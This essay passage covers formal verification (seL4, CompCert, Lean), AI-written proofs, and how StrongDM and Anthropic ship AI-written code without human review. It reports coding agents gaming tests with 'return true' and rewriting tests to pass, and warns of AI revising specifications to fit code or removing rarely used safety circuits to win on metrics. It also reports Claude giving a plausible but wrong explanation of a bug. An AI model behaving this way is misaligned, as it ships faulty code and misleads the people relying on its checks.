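The proof also covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that now looks after seL4. The team assumed that the remaining lines, which started the machine up, were correct, along with 600 lines of assembly code, the compiler and the hardware.

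### Looking for bugs in proved software

A compiler proved correct would remove one of those assumptions. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that it preserves a program's meaning during translation. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, software that writes random C programs. If the same program behaves differently when compiled by different compilers, at least one compiler must be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs and found some in every compiler.

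In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Because of one bug, CompCert could fail to treat −1 as smaller than a value that could only be 0 or 1. They also found that the developers' description of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert sometimes generated a number that was too large. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error.

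Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the proved middle section of the CompCert compiler, even after about six years of processor time. Their program generator, Csmith, did not produce programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so it tested only part of the C language. Still, this is unusually good evidence that a proof can prevent bugs in practice, because their testing found such bugs in the middle section of every other compiler they tested.

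In a comment on *Trust, But Verify*, a CompCert developer reports that Csmith later found cases in which newer versions of CompCert stopped with an internal error. CompCert's main theorem allows this, because it guarantees correct output only when the compiler produces output.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined software that keeps copies of data on several computers. Such software is hard to write because the copies must stay consistent even if messages are lost or a computer crashes. The team spent more than eight months searching three formally verified research systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the proved protocols.

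One verified server was written on the assumption that a single read from the network would always return a complete request, so it crashed when only part of a request arrived. The proof was valid, but it relied on a wrong description of the network. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the points where verified code meets the rest of the system, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

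### What a proof leaves people to trust

Anyone who relies on a proof still has to trust the specification, the checker and the assumptions about everything outside the proof.

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also has to require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats. A missing requirement is easy to notice in this example, but would be much harder to notice in a specification of several thousand lines.

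The checker is usually the safest of the three. Isabelle, the tool behind the seL4 proof, can export a proof for a small, separate program to check, which can catch mistakes in the main tool. But people also rely on the scripts and settings around the checker. Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could make the tools report an incorrect program as verified. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has settings that make it accept a statement without proof or skip part of a program. A user who sees only the final "verified" message could be unaware that someone had used these settings.

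A proof makes assumptions about things it doesn't check, such as the processor, the network and the language's supporting software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random tests of a file-compression program verified in Lean. The tests revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

### Will AI make proofs cheap?

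For most software, proof has cost more than the bugs it would prevent. In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects AI to change this. He calculates that the seL4 proof took half a person-day for every line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. If AI models can write them instead, far more software becomes worth proving correct. AI also creates more need for proof, since someone or something has to check all the code it writes.

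Proofs suit AI models because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again. Nobody has to read the proof, however long or ugly it is. Kleppmann hopes that people will eventually stop looking at AI-written code, just as they stopped looking at compiler output.

Kleppmann concedes that the difficulty will move to the specification, but he considers this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof. The seL4 figures support his view, since the abstract specification took about four person-months.

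But the team also found about 150 bugs in that specification while trying to prove the kernel correct. Each time the proof failed, people had to decide whether the code or the specification was wrong. An AI system that revises both until they agree could finish with a valid proof that the code matches a wrong specification. A kernel is also a relatively favourable case, because its designers know exactly what each operation should do, while few companies know this about their billing software.

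Galois, a company that specialises in formal verification, notes in *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* that proofs made with different tools rarely fit together, partly because researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of C. Even if proofs become plentiful, a company may struggle to combine them into a guarantee about a whole product. Galois thinks AI could help with this too.

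### How well AI writes verified code

How often language models produce verified programs varies greatly with the tool and the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which models without special training produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 27% in Lean. The rates probably differ partly because Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof.

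The same paper reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote correct code for 72.6% of 189 Lean tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. The figures for proof are already out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that later models have done substantially better than the best early score of 68% on one Dafny benchmark.

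In 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reported that AI models had translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from the proof language Rocq into Lean, with proofs that the translations were faithful. People solved six very difficult cases in about two days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that people would have needed about two and a half years for the proofs alone. Nobody had to write a specification for each translation, because the original statement served as one, much as the RTL does in equivalence checking.

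Most new software has no such original. *Can Coding Agents Write Verifiably Correct Software?*, wal.sh's notes on a 2026 keynote by the computer scientist Shan Lu, stresses that agents have only been shown to write proofs for fixed specifications that people wrote. If the agent also writes the specification and nobody validates it, the proof does not establish that the software is right.

Agents are also getting better at writing specifications. ScienceToStartup summarises a May 2026 study in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark. On the part of the benchmark that was itself correct, 81.3% of the agent's specifications passed a stricter test of equivalence to a reference version. These problems come with a clear description of what the program should do, so they do not test whether an agent can work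 out what a customer wants.

### Theorems that are certain before they are understood

Computers can check mathematical proofs that people do not yet understand. In 2026, AI systems proved several long-open conjectures, and computers checked the proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists Ehrhart's volume conjecture among the results with Lean proofs. The conjecture limits the size of convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only point inside them with whole-number coordinates. In two dimensions, the largest possible area is 4.5. The new proof establishes the limit in every dimension.

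Mathematicians can rely on a result once Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check, has accepted such a proof, even if many of them don't yet know why the result is true. They still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. This is easier for Ehrhart's limit, which is a single formula, (*n* + 1)^*n*/*n*!, where *n* is the number of dimensions, than for seL4, whose abstract specification is 4,900 lines long.

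## How do teams ship software that no person has read?

Hardly any commercial software comes with a proof like seL4's. Teams that release AI-written code without reading it rely mainly on tests, other AI agents that look for bugs, and the ability to undo a bad change quickly. Two companies have published fairly detailed accounts of how they do this. A team at StrongDM, which makes security software, bans people from reviewing the code. The AI company Anthropic decides how many people must approve a change to its coding agent, Claude Code, according to how risky the change is.

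### StrongDM's two rules

In July 2025, StrongDM set up a team of three to build software without writing any of it by hand. The software controls which users can access which of a company's online services. The team's two rules forbid people from writing code and from reviewing it, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). Instead, they write specifications and descriptions of how customers would use the product. Agents write the code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough.

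Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and chief technology officer, says a new version of Claude 3.5 in October 2024 made this possible. When earlier models worked on a program for a long time, their errors piled up until the program stopped working. Long runs with the new version tended to improve the program instead.

The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began taking shortcuts such as `return true`. Suppose a function decides whether someone may open a file, and its only test checks that a manager can. A function that consists of `return true` passes the test and lets everyone open the file. A second test that checks that a visitor is refused would catch this, but an agent could still write code that handles only those two people. If the tests are stored with the code, the agent can also rewrite a test to match whatever the code does.

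### Scenarios and copied services

The team's solution was to write what it calls scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code can't see them. A scenario might have a new accountant ask for access to the budget spreadsheet. After a manager agrees, the accountant should be able to open the budget but not the payroll file.

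An AI model judges the results, partly because much of the software uses AI and may respond differently each time. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of runs across all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. That seems a risky way to judge security software, because with a score of 97%, the 30 failures in every 1,000 runs could be slow responses or could all be cases where the accountant opened the payroll file. McCarthy does not say what score the team requires.

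To run the scenarios, the team built working copies of six outside services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. The programmer Simon Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026). The team gave its agents a service's public documentation and had them write an imitation. Jay Taylor, one of the engineers, added that they aimed for full compatibility with the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code that developers use to connect to it. Willison's screenshot of the Slack copy shows simulated new employees introducing themselves before they need access to other systems.

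The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies without reaching the real services' usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. But if the real Okta behaves in ways its documentation and client libraries don't reveal, the product could pass every scenario and then fail for a customer. The verified server that crashed when a request arrived in pieces had a similar problem, because its proof relied on a wrong description of the network.

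McCarthy gives no figures for bugs or outages, so it is hard to know how reliable the software is. Willison was impressed by the working demonstrations he saw after three months, but called security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. The team has published the code for a program that stores AI conversations, about 32,000 lines, so outsiders can inspect it. It has also released its coding agent as three specification documents, without code, for users to give to their own coding agents.

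### Seven layers at Anthropic

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, according to Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). Changes to Anthropic's main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has its own codebase but is under similar pressure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

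Wang writes that whether a person has read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check should catch it. The team wants most changes to involve no more than one person, who can be the author, without causing more incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo).

Each change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that has to pass certain checks before it joins the main codebase. It goes through seven layers, as paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, counts them:

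1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program before opening the pull request. A second agent, starting without the first one's context, reviews the changed lines.
2. Automatic checks run on every pull request, including tests on different platforms. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Others vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the author sees only those that survive the vote.
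4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from this review or the previous one also blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, here an AI model that judges risk, decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two.
6. The checks run again with the change applied to the newest version of the code, because two changes that work separately may not work together. Anthropic's employees get the change first, behind a switch that can turn it off. Users of the newest release follow, then users of the stable one.
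7. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble. They can turn the switch off, fix the fault or restore the old code.

Review agents can also keep finding things to fix indefinitely. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The review agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

The team includes the last two layers because it expects some bugs to get past the first five. Addy Osmani, who works on Claude Code and says he is not neutral, argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) that a team can stop reading code sooner if unread work is easy to check and failures are easy to undo. A broken menu in Claude Code is easy to undo, but restoring the old code does not undo a password leak, however quickly the team does it.

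### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic reduced human review in stages. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its March 2026 announcement of an automated reviewer, stressed that the tool would not approve pull requests because approval was "still a human call". By then, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%.

By July, Claude alone was reviewing changes to the "outer layers" of the product, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). People still reviewed critical changes to the core by hand. At first people had reviewed everything, but they stopped reviewing particular files once Claude was catching all the issues in them, which can only mean all the issues somebody noticed. After people stop reading a file, the team may not learn of a missed bug until it causes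 trouble. The team then adds the faulty pull request to a set of examples used to test every new version of the reviewer.

Some changes always need a person's approval, including changes to billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automatic checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, so if a change needs approval from two people, one engineer is not enough, however many Claude agents have looked at it.

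In November, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) described how other companies can adopt much of this process through a product called Claude Ship. One of its commands opens a pull request and then works on failed checks and reviewers' comments for up to seven days. The command will not commit changes to files that set Claude's own rules, so a person has to commit those separately.

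The product lets customers choose weaker rules than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives the example of requiring two people for billing code and one for test data, but it also warns customers about ways a change can merge without anyone reading it. If the code-hosting site GitHub requires one approval, Claude can give it. If the customer's policy requires one person, the change's author can count as that person. Claude can also approve a change that nothing has reviewed, because letting Claude approve a change doesn't automatically start a review.

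### More changes, fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%.

The share of pull requests that the team reverts can fall by 40% while the total number of reverts rises. With invented counts, if the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 2%, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 1.2%, reverts would rise from 20 to 24.

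Still, the real figures are encouraging, because the share of reverts would probably have risen if moving most of the reading to machines had let through many obviously broken changes. But comparing one team before and after cannot show that the review process caused the improvement. The team may have been using better models by September, or agents may have been splitting the same work into smaller pull requests, each less likely to need reverting. When Anthropic published the figures in mid-October, people had also had less time to find faults in the September changes than in the earlier ones.

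The team can also deal with a bug by turning a feature off or merging a further fix. If it came to prefer these to reverts, the share of reverts would fall even if the code was no better. The figure leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed. A more convincing test would randomly assign similar changes to human or automated review and follow both groups for several months.

Anthropic sells these tools, so it has a reason to choose flattering measures and dates, but it has also published less flattering results. According to Osmani, the company looked back at failures of its website, claude.ai, and estimated that an automated reviewer checking each change would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible, leaving the rest for other checks to catch.

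### End-to-end and property tests

Much of this process depends on tests, but a program can pass many tests that check very little. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends putting effort into three kinds, starting with end-to-end tests.

An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. For an online shop, it might register a customer, put an item in the basket, pay, and check that the confirmation page appears. Tests of the separate parts could all pass even if the payment form never loaded and the "Place order" button didn't work. The end-to-end test would fail, and a screenshot would show the agent where. Osmani considers such tests hard to pass with broken code, because the whole feature either works or doesn't. That depends on what the tests check, since one that ends at the confirmation page would miss a fault that charged the customer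 twice.

A property test states something that should be true for every input, and software then generates thousands of inputs to look for one that makes it false. One common property is that encoding a value and then decoding it returns the original value. Suppose a program saves a list of names as text with commas between them. The list "Ann, Bob" is read back correctly, but a single entry such as "King, Jr." comes back as two names. A programmer may not think to test a name with a comma, but a generator that includes punctuation will soon produce one.

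Another useful property is that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. If a shop's connection fails during a refund and the program tries again, the customer should still get only one refund. But somebody has to choose the right properties, because a compression program that leaves every file unchanged would still pass the encoding test.

### Differential and mutation tests

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as Yang and colleagues did with C compilers. Software teams often use it when they replace an old system, with the old system as the test oracle. Osmani suggests using random inputs or a sample of real traffic, ignoring trivial differences such as extra spaces, and keeping a list of intended differences.

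This helps when nobody has a complete specification. Thariq Shihipar, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that an old codebase may be the only copy of the specification a company has, because nobody knows every branch of it. But the old system's bugs become part of the specification too. If a new version of Excel correctly treated 1900 as a non-leap year, it would fail a differential test against the old version, and somebody would have to decide whether to copy the bug or add the difference to the list.

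Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and runs the tests on each altered version. If every test passes, the tests cannot detect that change. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and its tests try orders of $20 and $80. The tool changes "$50 or more" to "more than $50", and both tests still pass. Adding a test for an order of exactly $50 would detect the change.

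Mutation testing can miss the leap-year program's error about 1900. The program's tests used the years 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028. If the tool changes "divisible by 4" to "divisible by 2", all four tests still pass, so the programmer learns to add a year such as 2026. But the tool only alters existing code, and the program has no rule about century years. The tests could detect every altered version while the program is still wrong about 1900.

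### Claude reviewing Claude

The agents that write Claude Code, look for bugs in it and vote on those bugs are all Claude. The developer who writes as paddo admires the process but objects that if Claude has a blind spot, five copies of Claude will share it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes the same objection to StrongDM, where AI models both write the code and judge whether it satisfies users. Testing by humans is useful partly because a tester usually makes different assumptions from the programmer.

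In paddo's own work, after Claude reviews code, a model from another company, such as OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini, reviews it again. The logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 of these second reviews, and 29 of them found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out. Another let one user read another user's files.

The 44 serious bugs came from only about 10 changes, so these figures don't show that Claude misses serious bugs in more than half of all changes. The 51 are reviews rather than changes, and a troublesome change appears in the logs more often because it goes through more rounds of review. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. The 51 also come from 597 reports by second models, and include only those that paddo could match to an earlier Claude review of the same change. In the post, paddo doesn't explain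 how the changes that got both reviews were chosen.

There are other reasons for caution, most of which paddo acknowledges. Claude was working at medium effort. Some new code was added between the two reviews, so Claude hadn't missed every bug the second model found. Claude also decided which of the second model's findings were real, and rejected about a quarter. And paddo didn't compare these results with asking Claude to review the same code again, which might have found some of the same bugs.

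In paddo's other experiments, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company succeeded. Similarly, when Ron and colleagues had 23 models write the same program, models from different companies shared some mistakes but not all. Adding a second company's model therefore seems well worth doing, though it can't replace a different kind of check.

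At Anthropic, a failed test blocks a change even if every Claude agent favors it, employees use new features before customers do, and people approve the riskiest changes. These checks help most with faults that someone would notice in use. Employees may not notice a security hole, and Claude may have written the tests as well as the code.

### Robert C. Martin stops reading

Robert C. Martin, who had spent much of his career teaching programmers to write readable code, announced in July 2026 that he read none of the code his agents wrote. He said he could not take advantage of their productivity otherwise. His "extreme constraints" on the agents included mutation testing and the other checks already mentioned, as well as unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately, and Gherkin tests, which state the expected behaviour in structured English. He had "very high confidence" in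 code that passed them all.

Seemann reports that by October Martin had backed away from using the harness, the software and rules surrounding his agents. That does not mean he resumed reading the code, and Seemann warns that prominent programmers now change how they work with AI so quickly that a statement may be out of date within months. Martin's announcement is evidence that an experienced programmer found the method attractive, but he offered no measurements of how well it worked.

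In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) similarly tells readers to stop reading code unless it is truly critical. He has agents gather evidence that their work is correct, gets a review from a second family of models, and asks another model about the exceptions.

### How common is this?

Most teams still have people look at AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 82% of respondents said developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 47% also said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. Both can be true because a person can look at a change after an agent has reviewed it. 74% said a person always or usually verifies problems that an AI tool flags.

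Teams that review code manually may not read it carefully. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as those written by people. Many teams may therefore be closer to Anthropic's practice than their official rules suggest, but without its classifier or staged releases. Only 14% said their organisations consistently applied clear standards for reviewing AI-written code.

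Of the survey's 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 finished it. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if managers worry about reviewing. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The survey doesn't show how many other companies do the same, since the 18% who did not report reviewing most or all AI-written code may still review some of it. Only 22% said their organisations tracked the bugs that reached users, so most would struggle to tell whether reading less code did harm.

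## Is AI-written software like an automatically designed chip?

Chip designers no longer read gates, programmers no longer read the machine instructions that compilers produce, and few in either profession regret it. Many doubted that software could do the work well, but it did, and it let them build much larger systems. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at that security company rejects the argument that programmers may now be able to stop reading source code too, if they describe what they want, let agents write it and check the result. The engineer recalls hearing this argument repeatedly at a conference for people who build with AI.

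### How programmers stopped reading machine code

Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote machine instructions, either directly or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that these programmers considered efficient programming a creative art that no machine could take over. They had some evidence, since the existing "automatic programming" systems slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Some enthusiasts still advertised these systems as having "almost human abilities" to understand what a user needed.

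Backus led IBM's project to build Fortran, a language close to ordinary algebra, and a compiler to translate it. The economic reason to try was strong, because programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer. But he feared that customers would reject the compiler if the programs it produced ran only half as fast as handwritten ones. Most customers who heard the team's plans in 1954 and 1955 were sceptical. The team promised to finish the compiler in about six months and completed it in April 1957.

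The FORTRAN compiler rearranged calculations so thoroughly that the results often astonished the team that built it, though whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could work out what it had done. Backus and Heising (1964) judged in *FORTRAN* that the compiled programs usually compared well with handwritten ones if users wrote their loops in the recommended way.

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a programmer who wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes, but the program gave the wrong answer. He studied the output, found his mistake in one of his statements, corrected it and compiled the program again. He thought writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days, plus time for debugging.

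He never had to look at the 1,000 instructions, because the mistake was in something he had written himself and could read. Someone whose AI-written program gives a wrong answer may reread the request and find nothing wrong with it.

### A request leaves much undecided

A clinic might ask an agent for software that texts patients a day before their appointments. For an appointment at 9 a.m. on Monday, the program could send the text at 9 a.m. on Sunday, when nobody is at the clinic to take a cancellation, or on Friday. If a patient books at noon for 9 a.m. the next day, the 24-hour point has already passed, so the program has to send the text at once or not at all. The agent has to make these choices and may not mention them. A compiler also makes many choices, but they aren't supposed to change what the program does.

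In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Vando describes the difference in terms of semantics, the rules that fix what a program means. Programmers can rely on the rules set out in the 892-page Java language specification, but a prompt has no such rules.

This also makes the result harder to check. An equivalence checker can compare gates with RTL because both have exact meanings, but no program can compare code with "a day before" until somebody decides what that means. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues' *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* presents a way to estimate how likely AI-written code is to be wrong when there is no correct program or formal specification to compare it with. The estimate is based on how often a model's programs for the same request give different results. If one version texts Monday's patients on Sunday and another on Friday, at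 least one of them is not what the clinic wants. Matching results are weaker evidence that the code is right, because the versions may share a mistake, as many of the programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment did.

Sometimes an agent does start from a precise source, such as an old program to translate into another language. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds 1 to a number into Python, and all three wrote the obvious one-line version. Given the largest number a C integer can hold, usually 2,147,483,647, the Python version returns 2,147,483,648, while the rules of C allow the program to do anything. Trail of Bits treats this as a change of meaning that the models missed. That seems a little harsh, since the Python version is right wherever C defines an answer. But the original programmer may have relied on what one particular compiler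 did with that number, and the C code wouldn't show that.

### Does it matter that the code differs each time?

An AI model can write different code each time it gets the same request, which Trail of Bits considers a fundamental difference from compilers. Vando disagrees, arguing that people would still have to review AI-written code even if models always gave the same answer. If an agent's program for the clinic texted Monday's patients on the wrong day, writing the same program every time would repeat the mistake.

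Chip design supports Vando here. TimberWolf, the program that placed the cells on Intel's 386, worked by making random changes, and engineers accepted its layouts because other programs could check them. Haldar similarly argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that computing in general often gets dependable results from unpredictable parts. When a program does several things at once, the order of the steps is unpredictable, so programmers add rules that make the result come out the same. Haldar advises running AI-written code and comparing what it does with the intended result. This works only to the extent that somebody has written down the intended result.

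The variation does matter if a team wants to regenerate the code. Chip engineers can rerun synthesis and prove that the new gates still match the RTL. If the clinic gives its old request to a newer model, patients who used to get their texts on Friday may get them on Sunday. The team therefore has to keep the code. Pan (2026), in *LLM-as-Compiler Is a Metaphor Your Codebase Can't Survive*, argues that the code is what the team really owns, and that the prompts are more like chat messages than source code.

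### Could a specification become the new source?

The clinic could remove much of the ambiguity by specifying, for example, that the program sends each text at 10 a.m. on the last working day before the appointment, or immediately if the patient books later than that. MindStudio, which promotes an "AI compiler" that builds apps from plain-language plans, recommends treating the plan as the source and adding notes such as "amounts are integer cents" wherever it could be read in two ways.

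This seems a good idea, and the plan would be much shorter than the code. But people can add notes only about ambiguities they have noticed. The improved specification still doesn't cover what happens when a patient moves an appointment after the text has gone out. MindStudio claims that a plan like this can reproduce behaviour from one build to the next, but this can be true only of behaviour that the plan covers and that somebody checks.

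Some programs have unusually clear specifications. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes a program that takes apart commands written in bash and PowerShell, two widely used command languages. The program is critical to security and has been in use for months, but Stannard rarely reviews its AI-written code. He attributes this to a narrow and detailed task, thorough verification and quick feedback, and says that most projects lack these. It must also help that bash and PowerShell already determine what each command means, so nobody had to decide what the program's correct output should be.

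Defenders of unread code can also point out that people have always written programs from vague requests. Chip designers likewise write RTL from documents in ordinary language. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Hardware From Specifications Using AI*, a columnist who worked 30 years ago on tools for turning specifications into hardware reports never having seen a specification that was "complete, correct, and unambiguous". So vague requests alone are not a reason to trust agents less than people.

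But a programmer who is unsure about Sunday texts can ask the receptionist, and a colleague who reads the code may question the choice. Agents can ask questions too, and a team could require them to list every decision the request left open. The list would be much quicker to read than the code, but it would omit any decision the agent didn't recognise as one.

Reading the code is not a perfect safeguard either. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that faults in AI-written code are harder to spot than human ones because the code looks plausible even when it is wrong. The Trail of Bits engineer ran into this with Vendetect, a tool he had written to detect copied code. After it crashed for a user, Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it. The engineer had written that function months earlier and found Claude's explanation plausible. The rewrite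 stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and its tests failed. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the Mac's file system does not distinguish. Trail of Bits tells this story as a warning about AI-written code, but it also supports testing, since running the program exposed a mistake that the engineer had not caught from Claude's explanation.

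### Changing requirements and cheap repairs

Chip engineers freeze the RTL before manufacture, while most software keeps changing for as long as people use it. When RTL does change, engineers usually generate a new netlist, so it hardly matters whether the old one was easy to modify. A coding agent usually edits the existing program. If earlier edits have left three copies of the rule about when to send reminders, the agent may change two of them and miss the third. Pan warns about this kind of duplication. In *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, Verraes (2026) reports that practitioners disagree about whether duplication still matters, because some think tidy code mainly helps human readers and that agents have made changes easy.

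The contrast with chips may be weakening. Siemens (2025) argues that verification no longer ends at sign-off, because the work that chips do keeps changing after they ship. Still, a chip's circuit stays the same unless it is reconfigurable, while a software team may replace its program several times a day.

Faults are easier to fix in software than in a finished chip. Zalcberg writes in *AI tools* that software companies can legitimately ship something that is "good enough" and improve it later, whereas a timing fault in a finished chip costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay. An agent can also often run a program's tests in seconds, while a chip simulation may run overnight.

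A team can reasonably spend less on preventing faults that are cheap to fix. For illustration, an extra month of checking that lowers the chance of a $20 million chip respin by five percentage points saves $1 million on average, while the same reduction in the chance of a $10,000 website fault saves $500. A software team that copied a chip company's whole checking process could therefore be wasting money.

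But some software faults are as hard to undo as a leaked password. The clinic can't take back a text sent to the wrong person about somebody's appointment.

### Attackers look for the untested case

Suppose each reminder includes a link that ends in the appointment number, such as 48213. Patients tap the link and see the right details, so ordinary tests pass and nobody complains. But an attacker who changes the number to 48214 sees another patient's appointment, and can copy the clinic's whole diary by trying every number.

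A test for this is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. Osmani recommends that before a team merges any code that handles logins, payments, secrets or input from strangers, it have a person work out who might attack the code and how, and also run a security tool.

The compiler precedent is weaker here too. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lowercase letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It takes slightly longer for each correct letter before that, so an attacker who can measure the difference can work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26, or 208, guesses instead of up to 209 billion. A careful programmer makes the program check all eight letters every time. But a compiler may remove the extra checks because they can't change the answer. The program still accepts and rejects the same passwords, so ordinary tests can't detect the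 change.

Most programming languages give programmers no way to specify that a calculation must always take the same time. According to Trail of Bits, until recently there was no good way to force a compiler to respect this requirement, so programmers resorted to writing the sensitive parts in assembly language. The company has since added this ability to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Programmers could safely ignore machine code only when their source code could express everything that mattered to them.

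### Chip companies and AI-written RTL

Chip companies now use AI to write some of the RTL that their engineers used to write. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. OpenAI estimates that the changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and about 10% in its matrix unit, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The models also rewrote RTL for important parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor, improving measures of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD has included some of these changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture.

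These models started from existing RTL and used Synopsys's tools to check that their changes preserved its function. This is much closer to synthesis than to writing a clinic's software from a request. It is a little more complicated than synthesis, though, because one new multiplier produced its result after one clock tick instead of two. A checker that compares the two versions tick by tick would report a difference, so it has to allow for the change in timing.

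OpenAI also had its models design small processors from written specifications. All five models scored higher on this task than when they improved an existing design. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI cautioned that the models could leave out features such as performance counters, which record what a processor is doing. A simpler processor can therefore score well and still lack something its users need. OpenAI says future tests need stricter functional requirements, limits on area, and timing checks on the physical design.

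An essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *当AI开始设计芯片，错误将第一次被写进硅里* (2026), warns of a similar danger in real chips. Some circuits exist only for an emergency that may happen once in ten years. An AI model optimizing for area or power may remove them because they look like waste, and the chip will then score better on every measure the engineers chose.

People in the industry are cautious for other reasons as well. An AMD engineer writing in AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026) is enthusiastic about AI agents, but says that "a chip must be right" and wants to keep the agents within the established checks. The Semiconductor Engineering columnist would "run for the hills" from anyone who manufactured AI-written hardware without verifying it. In March 2026, Zalcberg thought that suppliers were overselling AI models that write a chip's entire RTL, partly because chip companies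 keep their RTL secret, so models have much less of it to learn from than they have of ordinary software. OpenAI's later results show that AI-written RTL can reach real chips, but for selected blocks rather than whole designs.

AI models have also made mistakes when writing the tests. *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models wrote tests from hardware specifications. A design known to be correct passed these tests only 15.7% to 21.7% of the time, so most of the failures had to come from the tests. Models may do better when they can see the RTL and the simulator's results. *AgentDV* (2026) points to a less visible risk. In AI-run verification, the expected answers often come from a reference model that AI has also written.

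### Practices that software teams can copy

Software teams can't copy the equivalence check without a precise source to compare against, but they can copy much of how chip engineers check the RTL itself. That work also starts from an imperfect document written in ordinary language.

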